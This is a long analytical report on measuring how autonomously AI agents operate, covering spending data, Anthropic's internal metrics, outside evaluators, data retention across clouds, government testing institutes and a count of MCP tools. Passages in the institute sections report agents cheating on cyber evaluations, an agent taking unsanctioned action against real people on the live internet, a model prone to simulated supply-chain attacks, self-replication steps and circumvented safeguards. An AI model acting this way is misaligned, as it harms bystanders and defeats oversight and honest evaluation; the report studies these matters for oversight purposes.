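Companies that handle businesses' payments have different data on AI use. Economists at Ramp, which sells corporate cards and expense software, study its customers' spending on AI. AI companies measure use in tokens, which are fragments of text. *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data* (Kharazian, 1 December 2026) reports that Sunday's share of the tokens businesses used fell from 9.8% in the last quarter of 2025 to 6.3% in the third quarter of 2026, about the same as Sunday's share of card transactions (6.5%). Kharazian argues that agents working around the clock would spread their use more evenly across the week, and concludes that employees still start and supervise most AI use during working hours.

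The figures do limit how much of the work could come from agents that run around the clock. An agent that ran evenly all week would do a seventh of its work, or 14.3%, on Sunday. If such agents used every Sunday token, they would account for about 44% of the week's total. The real share must be lower, because some people work on Sundays. The same calculation gives a limit of 69% for late 2025. Ramp's data are therefore good evidence that round-the-clock agents do not yet do most of its customers' AI work.

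Weekday peaks in token use are poor evidence that people supervise agents. The online shop's complaints agent might issue refunds without anyone checking and still be busiest from Monday to Friday, when most customers write in. A reader made this objection in the comments under Kharazian's note, and it seems right. A programmer who starts an agent on Tuesday morning, turns off the permission requests and goes to a meeting also produces weekday tokens. The data do support the narrower claim that people start most of the work in office hours.

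Businesses may have used more tokens on Sundays even though Sunday's share of the total fell. This would be true if total use grew by more than 56% over the period, which would be modest growth for AI in 2026. A changing mix of customers could also lower the share, for example if ordinary offices became customers alongside start-ups whose programmers work at weekends.

Ramp does not develop AI models, so its interests differ from OpenAI's and Anthropic's. But it is a company with private data and a product to promote, and its customers are not a random sample of businesses. Kharazian reprints a critic's complaint that he takes contrarian positions to draw attention to his company. The commenter who raised the weekday problem also suggested recording who started each session and who acted on the result. Card and token totals don't include this information, so it would have to come from the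 companies that run the agents.

### Anthropic's September measurements

In September 2026 Anthropic published more information about the agents it uses internally. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that AI companies track three things: how much AI research and development AI itself performs, how well people can oversee and intervene in agents' actions, and how a company divides its computing power. Anthropic published its own current figures and explained its methods so that other developers could use them.

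For the first measurement, Anthropic separates work in which AI collaborates with people from work that AI leads. Wheatley (2026) explains in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* that AI that leads makes more of the important decisions, such as which direction research should take. Campbell (2026) reports in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* that Claude leads 26% of the company's AI research and development. This is a closer measure of autonomy than OpenAI's estimates of human time because it concerns who makes the decisions. However, it is a single figure from one date at one company, and a rival that drew the line between collaborating and leading elsewhere could report 10% or 50% for similar work.

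The measurement of oversight is the most relevant to autonomy in products, but it covers agents on Anthropic's own systems, so it cannot replace the approval and interruption rates for customers that Anthropic reported in February. The figures for computing power show little about autonomy by themselves, but outsiders have a better chance of checking them, since Wheatley quotes Anthropic as calling computing power "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research.

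Outsiders cannot tell from a published method whether a company followed it. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the evidence on automated AI research as almost fully dependent on "patchy, voluntary releases" by companies. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has conceded a similar problem with his company's long safety reports, saying that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*).

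### Evaluators inside the company

Amodei made that admission while arguing that, as a remedy, outside evaluators should work inside the company. He set out the plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) on 12 September, and Nolan (2026) reported it the same day in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*. Anthropic later said the evaluators would come from several organisations and see roughly what its internal risk teams see. They would verify safety practices, report incidents and monitor measurements such as the three above.

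The plan has made some progress. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced that a team from METR had begun to receive access similar to an employee's. SecureBio and Accenture were also working as evaluators, and Anthropic was in early talks with others, including the AI company Hugging Face. Under Anthropic's criteria, an evaluator should not own shares in the company it examines or depend on it financially. In addition to the promise in Amodei's essay, Anthropic has signed a White House accord in which AI companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

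METR had started work a month before the essay. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, and they held about 15 interviews. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for data analysis. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR reviewed material including internal data on model performance, computing power and staffing, but did not have unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models.

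Even this limited access let METR correct Anthropic's public account. The public version of Anthropic's August risk report said that AI was speeding up the company's research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read the private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the central estimate in that version was just below two, and that Anthropic considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. One of the company's indicators implied 1.97, and METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

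In May, METR (2026) also challenged the quality of Anthropic's evidence in a review of an earlier risk report, which relied partly on a survey about the use of Anthropic's models. METR found that the survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk because of its sample size, framing and coarse questions. An evaluator could ask similar questions about autonomy data, such as how many users account for the longest turns or whether the classifier would classify the same input the same way twice.

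How much an evaluator can publish depends on its terms with the developer. When METR (2026) summarised its tests of Claude Opus 5.5 in September, Anthropic could review and edit the text before METR approved the final version. The terms of the November assessment let METR disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, which is better for readers because they at least learn that something is missing.

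So far, METR's published work from this access covers the speed of Anthropic's research. METR does not appear to have checked the company's oversight figures or recomputed any of the turn lengths and approval rates for customers, though its method would allow this. METR has also had deep access to OpenAI, and published a review of that company's internal monitoring of its agents in October 2026. An evaluator with access to both companies could apply one definition of a turn to both sets of records, much as trusted third parties in aviation pool data from rival airlines.

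The workload would be manageable. If each visit took as much work as METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic, visiting four developers twice a year would occupy about five people full time. Getting permission would be harder, because Anthropic and OpenAI decide which evaluators to admit and what they may see. A company whose figures had become embarrassing would have the most reason not to invite evaluators back.

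## What no single developer sees

An evaluator with full access to Anthropic or OpenAI could still study only the records those companies hold, and much agent activity leaves them few or none. How much they hold depends on how the customer gets the model. Suppose the online shop repairs its discount bug four times: in Claude Code on a business plan, through Anthropic's API under a contract that forbids storage, through a cloud company, and with a free model on the programmer's own computer. The first three repairs use Claude Opus 4.8, and in all four the agent opens the same files and runs the same tests.

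### One repair, four sets of records

Anthropic receives the whole of each Claude Code session. Under its *Data policies* as of September 2025, it keeps business and consumer sessions for 30 days as standard, but keeps a consumer's sessions for five years if the user lets Anthropic use them to improve its models. Business transcripts that an organisation can retrieve through the Compliance API, an auditing service, are now kept for six years by default. A tracker that wanted to rescore last year's sessions with a newer classifier would have to rely on the records kept for years, which come from particular groups of users.

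The second repair runs through the API under zero data retention (ZDR), a contract under which the provider does not store a customer's prompts and outputs after answering. Under Anthropic's *API and data retention*, the company may still keep content when the law requires it, or for up to two years if its safety systems flag it. Anthropic also keeps the results of its safety classifiers. Because the model has to process every request in full, automated checks can run at that moment, but afterwards Clio has no conversation to analyse.

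These contracts cover only an organisation's account, so Anthropic does not apply zero data retention (ZDR) if the programmer signs in to Claude Code with a personal account. They also do not cover Claude Managed Agents, a service in which Anthropic stores session transcripts until the customer deletes them.

For the third repair, the shop buys the model from a cloud company, and how much the developer can see depends on which one. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, states in *Data retention* that its Bedrock service keeps no prompts or outputs from Opus 4.8, whatever setting the customer chooses. Google Cloud leaves prompt logging off by default for other companies' models. On Microsoft's service, Foundry, Anthropic runs the model itself. In the version hosted on Azure, Microsoft's cloud, flagged content stays on Azure, while classifier scores, identifiers and usage data go to Anthropic's own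 systems, according to Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry*. Amazon and Google also sell versions for which Anthropic processes the data.

The fourth repair uses an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and run, with OpenClaw, an open-source agent. OpenClaw's *Session state on disk* describes a database on the user's machine that holds the conversation and the tool calls. By default, OpenClaw sends its makers a daily update check with the software version, operating system and processor type. Users can choose to add a few statistics, such as the number of sessions started in the past day, but these don't include prompts or model names. If the programmer connects OpenClaw to Claude instead, the requests go to Anthropic or a cloud company, under that company's terms.

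| Deployment | What remains after the repair | Who holds it, and for how long | With a Claude Fable model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, business plan | The whole session | Anthropic, 30 days as standard | No shorter than 30 days |
| Anthropic's API under ZDR | Classifier results; prompts and outputs only if flagged | Anthropic; flagged content for up to 2 years | Anthropic keeps everything for 30 days |
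| Amazon Bedrock | No prompts or outputs | Only the shop, if it keeps logs | AWS keeps everything for up to 30 days |
| Google Cloud, Google-managed | No prompts or outputs by default | Only the shop, if it keeps logs | Google keeps everything for up to 30 days |
| Microsoft Foundry under ZDR, hosted on Azure | Classifier scores, identifiers and usage data; flagged content | Anthropic, with flagged content on Azure for up to 2 years | Not offered in this version; 30 days when hosted by Anthropic |
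| Open-weight model with OpenClaw | The conversation and tool calls | The programmer, for as long as the file exists | Does not apply |

The last column reflects Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, which took effect on 9 June 2026. It requires data from Anthropic's most capable models to be retained for 30 days on every platform, unless Anthropic grants an exception. Customers with zero data retention (ZDR) normally have to give it up for work that uses Fable. But Anthropic does not always receive the retained data. AWS may review Fable conversations itself and does not share them with Anthropic.

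It is unclear whether Anthropic receives Fable 5 data from Google Cloud customers. Google Cloud tells customers that they must share the data with Anthropic for abuse monitoring, while Anthropic tells them that the data stay in Google's environment. One of these statements may be out of date. AWS had a similar requirement when it launched Fable 5 in June but has since dropped it.

The terms also vary between clouds for a single developer's models. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, Amazon keeps only flagged traffic from OpenAI's proprietary models, for up to 30 days. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform and zero data retention* states that Google logs all traffic from OpenAI's flagship models for up to 30 days, unless OpenAI approves the customer for zero data retention. Anyone estimating what OpenAI's customers do would need to know which cloud those customers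 use.

### How much is hidden

Revenue gives a rough idea of scale. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*, reports $16.3bn for the first half of the year and notes that Amazon, Google and Microsoft resell the company's models. The total does not separate cloud sales from direct ones. With that split, a tracker could use revenue to make a rough comparison of use in the two channels, if prices and discounts were similar. Futurum's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* explains that Anthropic records the full amount customers pay through clouds, including the cloud's cut, so a dollar of revenue would represent about the same amount of use in either channel.

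Claude Code brought in roughly 18% of Anthropic's annualised revenue in February 2026, based on Futurum's figure of over $2.5 billion for Claude Code and the $14 billion that AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* gives for the whole company. This is a poor estimate of the share of activity that Anthropic sees as whole sessions, because some Claude Code customers have zero data retention, a flat subscription can cover very different amounts of work, and the company's annualised revenue passed $47 billion within months.

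The available number for Bedrock is a count of customers. Parameter reports that more than 100,000 businesses run Claude through AWS, but one could be a bank with thousands of agents and another a firm that tried the model once.

Local use is even harder to track. Routing services, which pass requests to whichever model a customer picks, can calculate what share of their tokens goes to open-weight models. But that share covers only models hosted on servers, because a model running on a laptop sends nothing through a router. Public download counts are a partial measure at best, since one download can be used for a thousand sessions or none. The count of add-on installs described in OpenClaw's *Telemetry* includes only logged-in users. I would not estimate even a rough percentage for local agents from these numbers.

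### Who sees the rest

The company that deploys an agent usually has the best view. A shop that uses an agent for a repair, for example, can know who started the repair, which steps a person approved and whether a colleague rejected the result a day later. But it may not keep a record. Google Cloud leaves customers' request and response logging off by default, so a repair run with those settings could leave no stored conversation outside the shop's own agent software. Anthropic recommends that Foundry customers log at least the past 30 days of activity.

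Cloud companies can see how models from different developers are used. AWS and Google both sell models from Anthropic and OpenAI, so they could apply one definition of a tool call to the traffic they retain from both, which neither developer can do alone. But their terms restrict this, and Google keeps the logs of these models only to monitor abuse, so a study of autonomy would need a different permission.

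Software vendors collect a third kind of record, directly from their customers. Jellyfish Research found that one Claude Code session in a thousand lasted more than 94 minutes. It also found low supervision, meaning a person was active for at most 30% of the time, in 83% of the longest turns and 9% of ordinary ones. Much of this contrast may be arithmetic, because two minutes of attention make up half of a four-minute turn but about 2% of a 94-minute one, even if the user is equally careful in both. The data also cover only companies that chose to buy software for measuring their programmers.

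When someone runs a model locally, its use may be invisible to outsiders. OpenClaw users can export metrics and logs to a service they choose, but the feature is off by default.

### Why the hidden part probably differs

Customers often choose an arrangement because it keeps their data from the model's developer. InfoQ (2026) describes teams that picked Bedrock because their data stayed inside AWS. When Anthropic introduced its data retention rule in June, Microsoft limited its employees' use of Fable 5 while its lawyers assessed the terms, according to PYMNTS's *Microsoft Balks at Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 Data Retention Policy*. Banks, hospitals and law firms have similar reasons to limit what developers can see.

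These customers could give agents either more autonomy or less. A bank may require a person to approve every payment but also run agents unattended overnight on thousands of routine documents. People who run agents locally may give them more autonomy, since no company policy stops them from removing every permission request, but a weaker local model may need more help. The retention rule adds another difference, because customers who insist on zero data retention generally can't use Anthropic's most capable models.

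### What partial coverage can establish

A tracker can calculate how much this uncertainty matters. Let v be the share of all agent activity that it can see, and p the share of that visible activity that is highly autonomous. Visible, highly autonomous activity is then vp of the total. Anywhere from none to all of the hidden activity, 1 − v, could be highly autonomous, so the true share lies between vp and vp + (1 − v).

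Suppose a tracker sees 60% of sessions and finds that 20% of those are highly autonomous. The share across all sessions is then between 12% (0.6 × 0.2), if none of the hidden sessions are highly autonomous, and 52%, if all of them are. Collecting more records from the same visible customers would not narrow this 40-point range, because the other 40% of sessions would still be hidden.

New coverage can narrow the range. If a cloud company revealed half of the hidden sessions and 35% of them were highly autonomous, the known total would rise by 7 points and the range would shrink to between 19% and 39%. A random sample of the hidden sessions would narrow it further. If 30% of 400 sampled sessions were highly autonomous, the estimate for the whole population would be about 22% to 26%, allowing for ordinary sampling error. But if many of the sampled customers refused to take part, their sessions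 would remain unknown and the range would widen again.

An assumption can replace missing data, but whoever makes it must defend it. If the rate in hidden sessions is between half and twice the rate in visible ones, the true share is between 16% and 28%. Assuming only that hidden sessions are at least as autonomous as visible ones raises the lower limit from 12% to 20% and leaves the upper limit at 52%.

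Identifying a trend requires a weaker assumption than estimating a level. Suppose the visible rate rises from 20% to 30% while coverage stays at 60%. The new range for the overall rate, 18% to 58%, overlaps heavily with the old one, so the ranges alone cannot show that autonomy rose. But the visible increase adds 6 points to the overall rate, and the hidden rate would have to fall by 15 points to cancel it. A tracker could reasonably argue that such a large fall is unlikely while the visible rate is rising.

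That argument fails if coverage changes. If a new retention rule brought half of the hidden sessions into view, and only 10% of those were highly autonomous, the visible rate would fall from 20% to 17.5% without anyone changing how they work. Anthropic's June rule could have had an effect like this, and its later exceptions could reverse it. A developer that publishes autonomy figures should therefore also publish the share of its traffic they cover. Even then, v for the whole market would remain unknown until cloud providers and other developers did the same.

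### Privacy, and the counts that could survive it

The privacy case for these arrangements is strong, partly because a conversation that no one stores cannot leak later. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* reports that regulated businesses must control who sees privileged legal material, non-public information and drug-safety reports. Adding a company that stores their data can mean notifying every customer and rewriting contracts.

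Anthropic argues for retaining conversations to detect misuse. An attacker can spread a task over many sessions and accounts, or send hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden request until one works. A system that checks each request and then discards it will miss the pattern. Measuring how long an agent works also requires linking requests, but it needs far less information than recognising an attack, so it is hard to justify storing a hospital's conversations for that measurement alone.

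Under Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which Anthropic announced in September 2026, a customer can keep the logs in its own cloud account, under its own encryption keys. Anthropic's automated systems still scan recent activity for serious misuse and alert the customer, without requiring any Anthropic employee to read the logs. The Stack reports that OpenAI had introduced a similar policy a month earlier. Similar software could count approvals and return only the totals. Drug regulators work in a similar way when they send queries to health data that stay with their holders.

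Companies already collect some usage data without storing conversations. Google Cloud records token counts and response times under zero data retention (ZDR), and Anthropic may keep usage statistics from Claude Code if the customer has metrics logging on. An agent tool from Docker reports tool names, whether calls succeed, and session lengths by default. To measure autonomy, agent software would also need to report the permission setting, the number of approvals, refusals and interruptions, and whether a person or a program started the session. For API traffic, the customer's software could attach the same random number to every request in a session, so that the developer could link the requests without keeping their text.

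Even counting usage requires care with privacy. Docker warns that its reports can include the text typed after a command, which may contain prompts or file paths. OpenClaw has designed a more cautious way to count installations but has not yet switched it on. Each installation would send the date and a gap, apparently the number of days since its last report. It would send no identifier, so nobody could follow it from one report to the next. To count the installations active in a week, an analyst would include only the reports whose gap reaches back before that week. An installation that reported on Monday and Thursday would then count once.

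Counts cannot show whether a task was difficult or whether an approval came before the step that mattered. If the contract allowed it for this purpose, a developer could have a classifier score each request as the model processes it and keep only the score, as Anthropic does for safety. But no one could later check the score against the conversation or rescore the conversation with a better classifier. To do either, a tracker would need transcripts from customers who agree to share them, and those customers may well supervise their agents differently from customers who refuse.

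## Government institutes that test models

A government institute can measure agents without anyone's transcripts because it sets the tasks itself. The UK's AI Security Institute, part of the science and technology department, has tested models since November 2023. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) combines two years of results from more than 30 systems.

Developers gave the institute API access to the models, in some cases before release or with different safeguards from the public version. For the autonomy tests, the institute gave each model tools and a task to complete without human help. It usually ran each task ten times per model and averaged the success rates. A score of 40% can therefore describe a model that always completes 40% of the tasks and always fails the rest, or one that completes each task 40% of the time. A user could leave the first model unsupervised on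 the tasks it always completes, but would have to check the second model's work every time.

### Results by type of task

| Task type | What the institute measured | Earlier result | Later result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Success on tasks that take an expert at least an hour | Under 5%, late 2023 | Over 40%, mid-2025 |
| Cyber, by length | Length of task that models complete half the time | Under 10 minutes, early 2023 | Over an hour, mid-2025 |
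| Cyber, by difficulty | Success on apprentice-level tasks | Under 9%, late 2023 | 50%, 2025 |
| Self-replication | Best success rate on 11 simplified tasks | Under 5%, early 2023 | Over 60%, summer 2025 |

The hours and minutes in the table are estimates of how long an expert would need, as in METR's time horizons. The self-replication tasks, such as passing a bank's identity checks or buying computing power, are steps an AI system would have to take to copy itself onto other computers. Models did best at obtaining money and computing power, but struggled to copy themselves and keep their access afterwards.

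Passing the steps separately is much easier than completing them in sequence. A model with an independent 60% chance of passing each of four steps would complete all four only 13% of the time. The institute found the same weakness in other tasks in 2025. Models could retrieve the DNA sequences needed to design a plasmid, a small ring of DNA used in genetic engineering, but often failed to join them in the right order. In a simulated attack on a computer network, models completed the easiest of the first three stages increasingly often but rarely completed the other two.

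### The 2026 update

The AI Security Institute said it aimed to publish regular editions of the report. Its list of publications, *Updates on AISI's work*, showed no second edition by late October 2026, but the institute had updated parts of the series separately. The most important update for autonomy is *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May 2026.

In November 2025, the institute estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, its estimate was 4.7 months. Task length would grow almost threefold in a year at the first rate and almost sixfold at the second. Part of the difference may come from the choice of period, since the newer estimate starts in late 2024, when reasoning models appeared, while the Trends Report's figures went back to early 2023. When the institute left out each model in turn,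 the newer estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5 months. METR's data on software tasks gave a similar doubling time of 4.2 months.

Two later models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, did much better than either trend predicted. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated network attacks, succeeding in six of ten attempts at one and three of ten at the other. The weakness with long sequences that the institute had reported in December had largely gone by May, at least on networks with no active defences.

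These models also showed the limits of the test. The longest task in the suite would take an expert 12 hours, and only six tasks would take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt, so the institute could not tell how long a task would have to be before the model started to fail. The institute is building harder tests, but until they are ready, its measure could level off while models continue to improve.

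The institute limits these models to 2.5 million tokens per task. Without the limit, their success rates are too high for it to calculate a time horizon. Keeping the same limit makes results comparable from year to year, but it holds back newer models more than older ones, because newer models make better use of extra tokens. The measured trend may therefore be too slow. The institute later found that raising computing limits changes how fast frontier models appear to improve.

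Cheating creates an error in the other direction, because an agent can raise the success rate by reaching the answer in a way the testers did not intend, without having the skill the task was meant to test. In July 2026, the institute reported finding cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

### Capability can move without autonomy

Even a perfect version of this series would measure models' capability, not how autonomously they act in use. When auto mode became the default for many Claude Code users, they probably approved fewer actions. The institute's results for the same model would not have changed, because nobody approves an agent's actions in the institute's tests.

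Models can also become more capable without being given more autonomy in use. In the months before January 2026, the length of the typical turn in Claude Code hardly changed, while the institute's estimate implies that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every few months. A bank that requires its staff to approve every payment will still require it after a more capable model arrives. Apart from one chart about publicly listed tools for finance, the autonomy results in the Trends Report do not depend on how much supervision agents in the country receive.

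The tests also differ from ordinary products, in some ways that lower the results and others that raise them. The token limit and the institute's simple agent software make models less capable than they would be in a good commercial product. But the AI Security Institute's *Incident Report*, from August 2026, explains that the institute tests models under deliberately permissive conditions, with open internet access and some safety filters off. A customer's agent may have restricted internet access and all its safety filters on.

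This kind of testing has a privacy advantage because the tasks are artificial, so the institute doesn't need records of what real people and businesses do with their agents. The testing did affect real people in one incident. The institute ran a cyber challenge 122 times, and in ten of those runs an agent took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations on the live internet.

### Access by agreement

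The UK's AI Security Institute mostly depends on developers' consent to test models, though it can test open-weight models without asking anyone. It has a research agreement with Google DeepMind and a partnership with Microsoft, and it describes its security work with Anthropic and OpenAI as voluntary. Its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) says the institute is not seeking to mandate requirements for developers.

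This access requires confidentiality. According to *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*, the AI Security Institute had previously shared its results mainly within government and with AI companies. The Trends Report combines the results without naming models or companies, and withholds details of the most dangerous tests to prevent misuse. Readers can see that the best models improved but not which companies developed them, so nobody could use the report to connect a model's test results with its developer's usage data.

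Institutes can also publish results late. The estimate of 4.7 months dates from February 2026, but the institute published it in May. At that rate, task lengths grow by more than half in three months. The delay was longer for the AI Security Institute's estimates of how far open-weight models trail the best closed ones in cyber tests. It measured a gap of six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025, but did not publish an analysis until July 2026. By then the gap had narrowed to between four and seven months.

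The institute has published unwelcome findings despite its cooperation with developers. The Trends Report says that the institute found ways around the safeguards of every system it tested. In September 2026, the institute reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was more likely than the company's earlier models to carry out unsanctioned attacks on software suppliers in simulations. These findings are better evidence of independence than a developer's study of its own models could be. But outsiders don't know what the institute has chosen not to publish, and a developer that disliked its findings could give it less access to the next model.

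### The United States

The American institute is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes an arrangement similar to the UK's, in which the centre makes voluntary agreements with developers and evaluates capabilities that may threaten national security. The centre concentrates on "demonstrable risks", such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. It also assesses foreign systems, and has published evaluations of the Chinese open-weight models DeepSeek V4 and GLM-5.2. Its listed work does not include assessing how closely people supervise agents in ordinary products.

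On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026), which added a second way for the government to access models. The order called for a voluntary framework under which the government could examine leading models up to 30 days before release (Conner, *The Many Open Questions*, in the legal publication Lawfare, 2026). It states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing. According to Just Security, another legal publication, the administration could not lawfully have created a mandatory licensing system without authority from Congress.

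"Voluntary" soon became a doubtful description. On 12 June, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which removed them from public use until 1 July. Two weeks after the controls began, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners and said the government had asked it to. Conner argues in the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that these steps together amount to licensing. The think tank is a critic of the administration, but the events support at least the weaker claim that a developer would now find it risky to refuse a government request.

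The government finished the framework by August and has kept it secret. The AI Now Institute, a research organisation, noted that only participating companies would see the details. Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit, sued for the documents under the Freedom of Information Act. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported in November that the administration had declined to produce key documents, despite a September agreement with the nonprofit. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) reports that the government withheld all 60 pages it had found, including a seven-page framework dated 31 July.

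Some secrecy is reasonable, because a developer that knew the exact tests could train a model to pass them. Tech Policy Press suggests that officials keep their test questions classified but publish the threshold that determines which models they review. The actual secrecy goes much further, and Conner points out that it isn't clear which models the framework covers, so even a published count of reviews would be hard to interpret.

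Stronger access before release would do little to help track autonomy. A model that is 30 days from release has no customers yet, so there are no approvals or interruptions to count. The government would learn how much autonomy a model exercises in use only if it also asked for usage records after launch, and nothing public suggests that the framework requires them.

### The European Union

The EU has the clearest legal power to ask for such records. Under Article 91 of the AI Act, the European Commission, acting through its AI Office, can require the provider of a general-purpose model to hand over its technical documentation and any further information needed to check that it complies with the law. If that is not enough, Article 92 lets the Commission evaluate the model itself and demand access through an API or to the source code. A provider that refuses or gives misleading answers can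 be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026.

The Commission has broad power to request information, but only what it needs to check compliance, so it may not request figures just because they would make useful statistics. Providers of the most capable models must assess and reduce systemic risks, and the Act's definition of those risks can include loss of human control. The AI Office could therefore argue that it needs a developer's approval rates and turn lengths to judge whether the assessment is sound. A developer could reply that such figures describe its customers' habits rather than the model. The AI Office would have a stronger case for requesting figures on Claude Code or Codex, where one company makes both the model and the product, than on the online shop's complaints agent.

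It is unclear whether the AI Office has used Article 91 yet. The office has had this power for only four months, and the Act lets it hold an informal "structured dialogue" before sending a formal request. Even a successful request might not produce public figures, since the Act requires officials to protect trade secrets and other confidential information. The office could still publish totals that combine several developers' figures, much as the UK institute does with its test results.

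### Changes of name, mandate and budget

A public body can keep publishing results after a developer loses interest in doing so, but it also has to survive changes of government. The UK institute began in 2023 as a taskforce with £100 million. It became the AI Safety Institute that November and the AI Security Institute in February 2025, when ministers directed it towards serious risks with security implications and away from bias and freedom of speech. In *Our 2025 year in review*, its director, Beaumont (2025), described the mission as having "sharpened". The tests of autonomous capability continued through the change, probably because they are relevant to both safety and security. A count of how often office workers approve an agent's actions would fit a security mandate less well.

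The US institute has struggled more. Congress allowed it up to $10 million in 2024, a fraction of the UK institute's starting budget. Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) reported that the institute had narrowly escaped major cuts and had been left out of an AI summit in Paris. Less than a week after that report, in June 2025, the Commerce Department announced a different name, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). NIST (2025) described CAISI as industry's main point of contact within the government for testing.

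The latest change came in autumn 2026, when CAISI became CAISSI. TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* reported that the president had ordered agencies to call artificial intelligence "Super Intelligence", which is apparently the reason for the new name. The renaming is cosmetic, but the institute's mandate now also includes representing American interests against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments. Even if it is independent of any single developer, an institute with that job may be reluctant to publish a trend that strengthens the case for regulation.

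Both institutes have nevertheless kept testing models and working together, and in July 2026 they published a joint assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3. Tracking autonomy also requires a data series, however, and the American evaluations of DeepSeek V4 and GLM-5.2 only assess individual models. The UK institute has come closest to producing one with its cyber time horizons, which it has kept on the same token limit even though the limit makes the models look weaker.

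The institutes' international network began in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and had been renamed the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science by February 2026. Its members ran a joint exercise on testing agents in July 2025 and met in Seoul a year later to work on best practice in evaluation. Its work so far has concentrated on how to test models, though agreeing on a shared definition of an approval or a turn would also suit its focus on measurement.

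The US framework could make this cooperation harder. One of Conner's open questions is whether it prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, the UK institute could lose early access to American models and have to test them after release.

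## The UK institute's count of 177,000 agent tools

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has also studied agents outside the laboratory, using a method that doesn't require developers' cooperation. In a March 2026 study, Stein counted the tools people published online for agents and tracked how often others downloaded them.

### The Model Context Protocol

The tools in the count all use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in November 2024. Without a shared standard, a programmer has to write separate code to connect each AI application to each outside service. An MCP server is a small program that offers the functions of a service, such as a calendar or a web browser, as tools that any compatible agent can use. Stein's summary for the institute compares MCP to a universal plug.

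Suppose the online shop's complaints agent connects to three MCP servers, for the order database, the payment company and email. As *Understanding the Hierarchical Structure and Functional Landscape of the Model Context Protocol* (Tang, Chen and Xiao, 2026) describes, the agent software first requests a list of tools from each server and passes their names and descriptions to the model. When a customer complains about a wrong total, the model picks the order lookup tool and fills in the order number. The software sends that call to the order database's server, which returns the order, and the model chooses the next tool.

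The tools therefore limit what an agent can do. If the shop never connects the payment server, the agent can apologise for the wrong total but can't issue a refund. Stein calls the set of actions an agent can take its action space, and argues that public tools are an early sign of how it is growing. For example, an unofficial Google Calendar server appeared on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, in December 2024, before Anthropic and OpenAI added calendar tools to their chatbots in April and August 2025.

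### Collecting and classifying the tools

Stein searched GitHub and Smithery, a directory of MCP servers, and found 73,338 candidate servers. Removing duplicates, servers that no GitHub user had starred, and entries that were documentation or unrelated code left 19,388 servers. Their descriptions listed 177,436 tools.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 then labelled each tool as perception if it reads data, reasoning if it analyses data, or action if it changes something outside the agent. For the shop, looking up the order is perception, working out the correct total is reasoning, and issuing the refund is action. Claude also labelled each server as narrow-purpose if it connects to one service, or general-purpose if it gives access to something as unrestricted as the web or a whole computer.

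Stein estimated which tools people use by matching the servers to monthly download counts from NPM and PyPI, two public libraries of software packages. Only 3,854 servers, about a fifth, had a match. Stein counted each download as one use of every tool on the server. If the order server has one tool for reading orders and three for changing them, 100 downloads add 100 perception uses and 300 action uses, even if the shop only reads orders.

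Fourteen people with master's degrees or doctorates in machine learning checked Claude's labels by each classifying 100 tools or servers without seeing its answers. They agreed with Claude 81% of the time on whether a tool was for perception, reasoning or action. That is a good result, because about half of the tools are perception tools, so always choosing perception would have matched Claude only about half the time.

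The labels that sort servers into general-purpose and narrow-purpose are much less reliable. Six validators agreed with Claude on 72% of them. Because Claude labelled only about 21% of all servers general-purpose, answering "narrow-purpose" every time would have matched its labels about 79% of the time. The validators agreed with Claude only modestly more often than chance would predict.

### The results

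| Measure | Earlier | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Published tools | About 4,888 (January 2025) | 177,436 |
| Action tools, share of downloads | 27% (November 2024) | 65% |
| General-purpose tools, share of downloads | 41% (November 2024) | 50% |
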